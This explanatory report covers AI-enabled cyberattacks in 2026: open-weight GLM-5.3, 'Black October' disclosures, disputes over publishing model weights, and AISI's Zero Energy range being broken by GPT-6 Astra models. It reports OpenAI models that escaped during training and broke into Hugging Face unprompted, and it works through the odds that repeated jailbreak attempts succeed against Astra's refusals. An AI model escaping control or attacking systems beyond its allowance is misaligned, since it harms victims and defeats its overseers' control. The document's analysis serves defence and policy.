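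His conclusion about April has a separate weakness. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws for almost five months when GLM-5.3 came out. Mozilla alone fixed 423 flaws in April, and an attacker with Mythos Preview's weights early that month could have looked for the same flaws. If GLM-5.3 turns out to do little harm, the defenders' head start may be part of the reason.

The head start was also limited, since most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unfixed in late May. Lambert could also reply that in April few criminals had the hardware to run such a large model, and that ARTEX did not yet exist. But that argument is about attackers in April, and what happened in GLM-5.3's first month cannot settle it.

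### Black October

Later in October, so many critical vulnerabilities became public that people started calling the month "Black October". The vulnerabilities included PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, a platform companies use to store and manage their code.

*The Hackening Has Begun* (Kedrosky, 2026) reported on 24 October that 5.2% of all critical vulnerabilities ever disclosed had come out that month, and that roughly half of all those ever disclosed had come out in 2026. These figures imply that October's daily rate was only about a third higher than the average for January to September, so most of the increase had come earlier in the year. October probably stood out because of which programs were affected.

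The number of flaws that people find and report can rise because defenders are working harder. Martin reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said on 3 November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, which runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in its kernel in the previous month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

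Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Many of the attacks used old weaknesses rather than newly disclosed flaws, but the rise had apparently begun weeks before officials announced it.

Attackers also learn where to look from disclosures. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). That figure covers only the flaws that attackers exploit, which have historically been a small minority.

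For this reason, some security specialists disliked the alarm. In Between The Hacks' *Black October*, Chuck Davis agrees that PHP2Shell and a flaw in the compression software Brotli deserved serious attention. But he objects to treating every critical flaw as an emergency, because a severe flaw may not be urgent for an organisation that hardly uses the program or keeps it off the internet. Warnings that ignore this don't help administrators decide what to fix first.

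Counts of attacks can also mislead. Kedrosky notes that the Port of Los Angeles now reports more cyberattacks in a month than it did in whole years before 2020. The port foiled these attacks, so the figure counts attempts to get in and doesn't measure damage.

### Lambert's revision

On 25 October, Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand asked in the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* whether they had been wrong about open-weight models and what would change their minds. Five days later Lambert wrote that he was not a security expert, and that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it".

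He now had doubts about the word "fine". He wrote that it suited people who already expected a difficult period but understated the disruption to everyone else. He expected the software industry to have to change how it works, at considerable expense, and gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted an unstable period in measured terms.

Lambert still considered some of the warnings from April exaggerated, including the podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. He found the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz more reasonable. Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos" because attackers would have zero-days for almost all software. So far, Lambert wrote, that chaos had affected only people who run large digital products. He also pointed out that an exploit like Epoch AI's for Firefox is only one step of an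 attack.

The revised claim is more plausible but harder to refute, because "fine" now includes a costly upheaval as long as public infrastructure keeps working. Lambert also took reports of strain among incident responders as a sign of "the system working", but one would expect the same strain shortly before a system stops coping.

### Publishing what cannot be withdrawn

The case against releasing such models applies even if no disaster has happened yet, because a developer can publish weights later but can never take them back. That is a reason to wait if nobody knows how much harm a model will do. Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and objected mainly to GLM-5.3's lack of meaningful safeguards.

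Henry Papadatos of SaferAI went further, saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argued that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. The Next Web, which reported his view in August, added that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covered certain closed frontier models but reportedly did not yet cover open ones, which cannot be recalled after release.

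Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, sees open models as a defence. He said the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now* recounts that his company turned to a downloaded GLM-5.2 in July, when hosted models refused to help it investigate a break-in by OpenAI models that had escaped during training. Keeping model weights secret would not have prevented the break-in and would have made the response harder.

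Papadatos called Delangue's claim overstated. The example does support the narrower claim that defenders need a model that will analyse malicious code at short notice and that they can use without anyone's permission. Programmes for vetted defenders can meet part of that need, but an organisation in the middle of a break-in may not have time to apply. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this work although it was far worse than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits, so the case is stronger evidence for publishing models like GLM-5.2 than for publishing every later and more dangerous one. A defence also protects millions only if millions install it, and the victims of the autumn's attacks had often failed to install much older defences.

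Other arguments for openness have little to do with security. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers the clearest to be that open models keep a few companies from gaining too much power. The article also describes a dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants more open American models. Both have a commercial interest in the outcome. People who accept Seger's argument and also believe that open models lead to more attacks could still disagree about how much extra crime to tolerate to avoid that concentration of power.

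### Why attackers can move first

Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. He started from a maxim he credited to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. Much defensive work has no clear point at which it has succeeded, so someone has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

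Martin reports that Chismon did not think autonomous defence was ready to be relied on. He recommended starting with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat intelligence, and improving security in "the traditional way" in the meantime. The NCSC was itself building Cyber Shield, a system in which agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

The record since April fits only part of this argument. Defenders were the first to gain from finding flaws, as the Glasswing partners had found thousands of serious ones by late May, months before the known rise in AI-assisted attacks. A defender's agent gets the same clear signal as an attacker's when it looks for a flaw, because a test program either triggers the flaw or doesn't. The asymmetry Chismon describes starts afterwards, when somebody has to install the fix on a system that people are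 using.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. In June, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) had raised the related concern that efforts to keep powerful models from attackers could divert money and political attention from upgrading weak infrastructure.

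This argument describes defenders well. The flaws behind most of the autumn's intrusions were old, and the fixes were mostly routine work that nobody had done. It also fits established criminal businesses, which have tended to adopt AI slowly. It fits a lone attacker with a finished tool less well. The first known misuse of ARTEX came at most two months after its publication, and the apparently unskilled person who attacked South Korean financial companies had no organisation to change. If institutions adapt at their usual pace and some attackers hardly need to adapt, the argument is a reason to expect more harm in the near term, though it is often taken as reassuring.

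### Which forecasts could turn out wrong

Much of the dispute is hard to settle because few of the people involved said what would prove them wrong.

| Forecast | Date | Could it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Wiblin: Mythos in criminal hands would be a disaster | April 2026 | Not clearly, because he set no threshold for a disaster |
| Five Eyes: AI will transform cyber operations within months | June 2026 | Not clearly, because they did not define the transformation |
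| Lambert: faster growth in incidents, but no leap | October 2026 | Only if he says how large an increase would count as a leap |
| Horne: a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months | November 2026 | Partly, since the NCSC can count incidents, but a prospect may not come true |
| NCSC: fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 | May 2025 | Yes, at the end of 2026 |
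| NCSC: AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years | November 2026 | Yes, in November 2028 |

The NCSC's forecast from May 2025 had nearly held up by early December 2026, since people still chose the targets in the known campaigns. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to reconcile with the forecast, because OpenAI's models carried it out without anyone directing them to. However, the NCSC was forecasting what attackers would do.

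The infrastructure forecast in the headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) has a deadline, but a single modest attack would fulfil it, and the FBI was already reporting AI-assisted campaigns against such targets in other countries. A forecast about harm would have to specify how high a countable measure, such as the number of breach reports that Japan's privacy regulator receives, will rise by a given date.

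### A network with no planted flaw

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest cyber range the institute had built. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

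The network has separate sections for general business, system management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated security software, and a dedicated computer for administrators. AISI had built a route for models to find into its earlier ranges, but not into this one. The models started with a connection to the network but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

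| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and that the models solved it the first time it was used. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done on its ranges before.

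*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. No security team was watching, one group of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to the internal network than AISI had intended. But the task was harder in other ways, because Zero Energy had no forgotten old systems or employees who make mistakes, and most real companies have both. AISI called its result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human partner could improve on it.

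AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public could not simply repeat the test. OpenAI's *path to astra* says that in the company's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. In practice, attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts, so a persistent attacker risks losing access.

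Another tester found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. Defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they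 respond in time. The agency asked organisations to take systems off the internet where they can, install fixes on the rest within hours, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### How long before an open-weight model can do the same

The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC relied on AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. Other measurements of this lag, counted from GPT-6.2 Astra's launch in mid-November 2026, give later dates.

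| Lag measured for earlier models | What the researchers measured | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 months (AISI, as the NCSC used it) | Hacking ability | Mid-March to mid-May 2027 |
| 6 to 7 months (Barry) | Index of hacking tests | Mid-May to mid-June 2027 |
| More than 8 months (Irregular) | Multi-stage attacks | After mid-July 2027 |

These lags may not hold for a jump of this kind. AISI warned in July that its figure came from models that had caught up with ordinary progress. Zero Energy also tests the kind of ability that has spread most slowly. In less than five months, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but it did much worse on long attacks with many connected steps. The experimentation AISI saw on Zero Energy may be harder to teach with automatically graded exercises than exploit-writing was.

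The lag could also be shorter. GPT-6 Astra also solved the range and was already available in October, so followers have had longer to catch up than assumed in the table. Z.ai more than doubled its model's ExploitBench score in under two months without a new base model. But a developer could keep its weights private, in which case attackers would have to get the capability another way.

NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) extends the agency's projections to 2028. It forecasts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure by November 2028. If its forecast for open-weight models is right, anyone with the necessary hardware will have been able to run a model of this kind for at least ten months by then.
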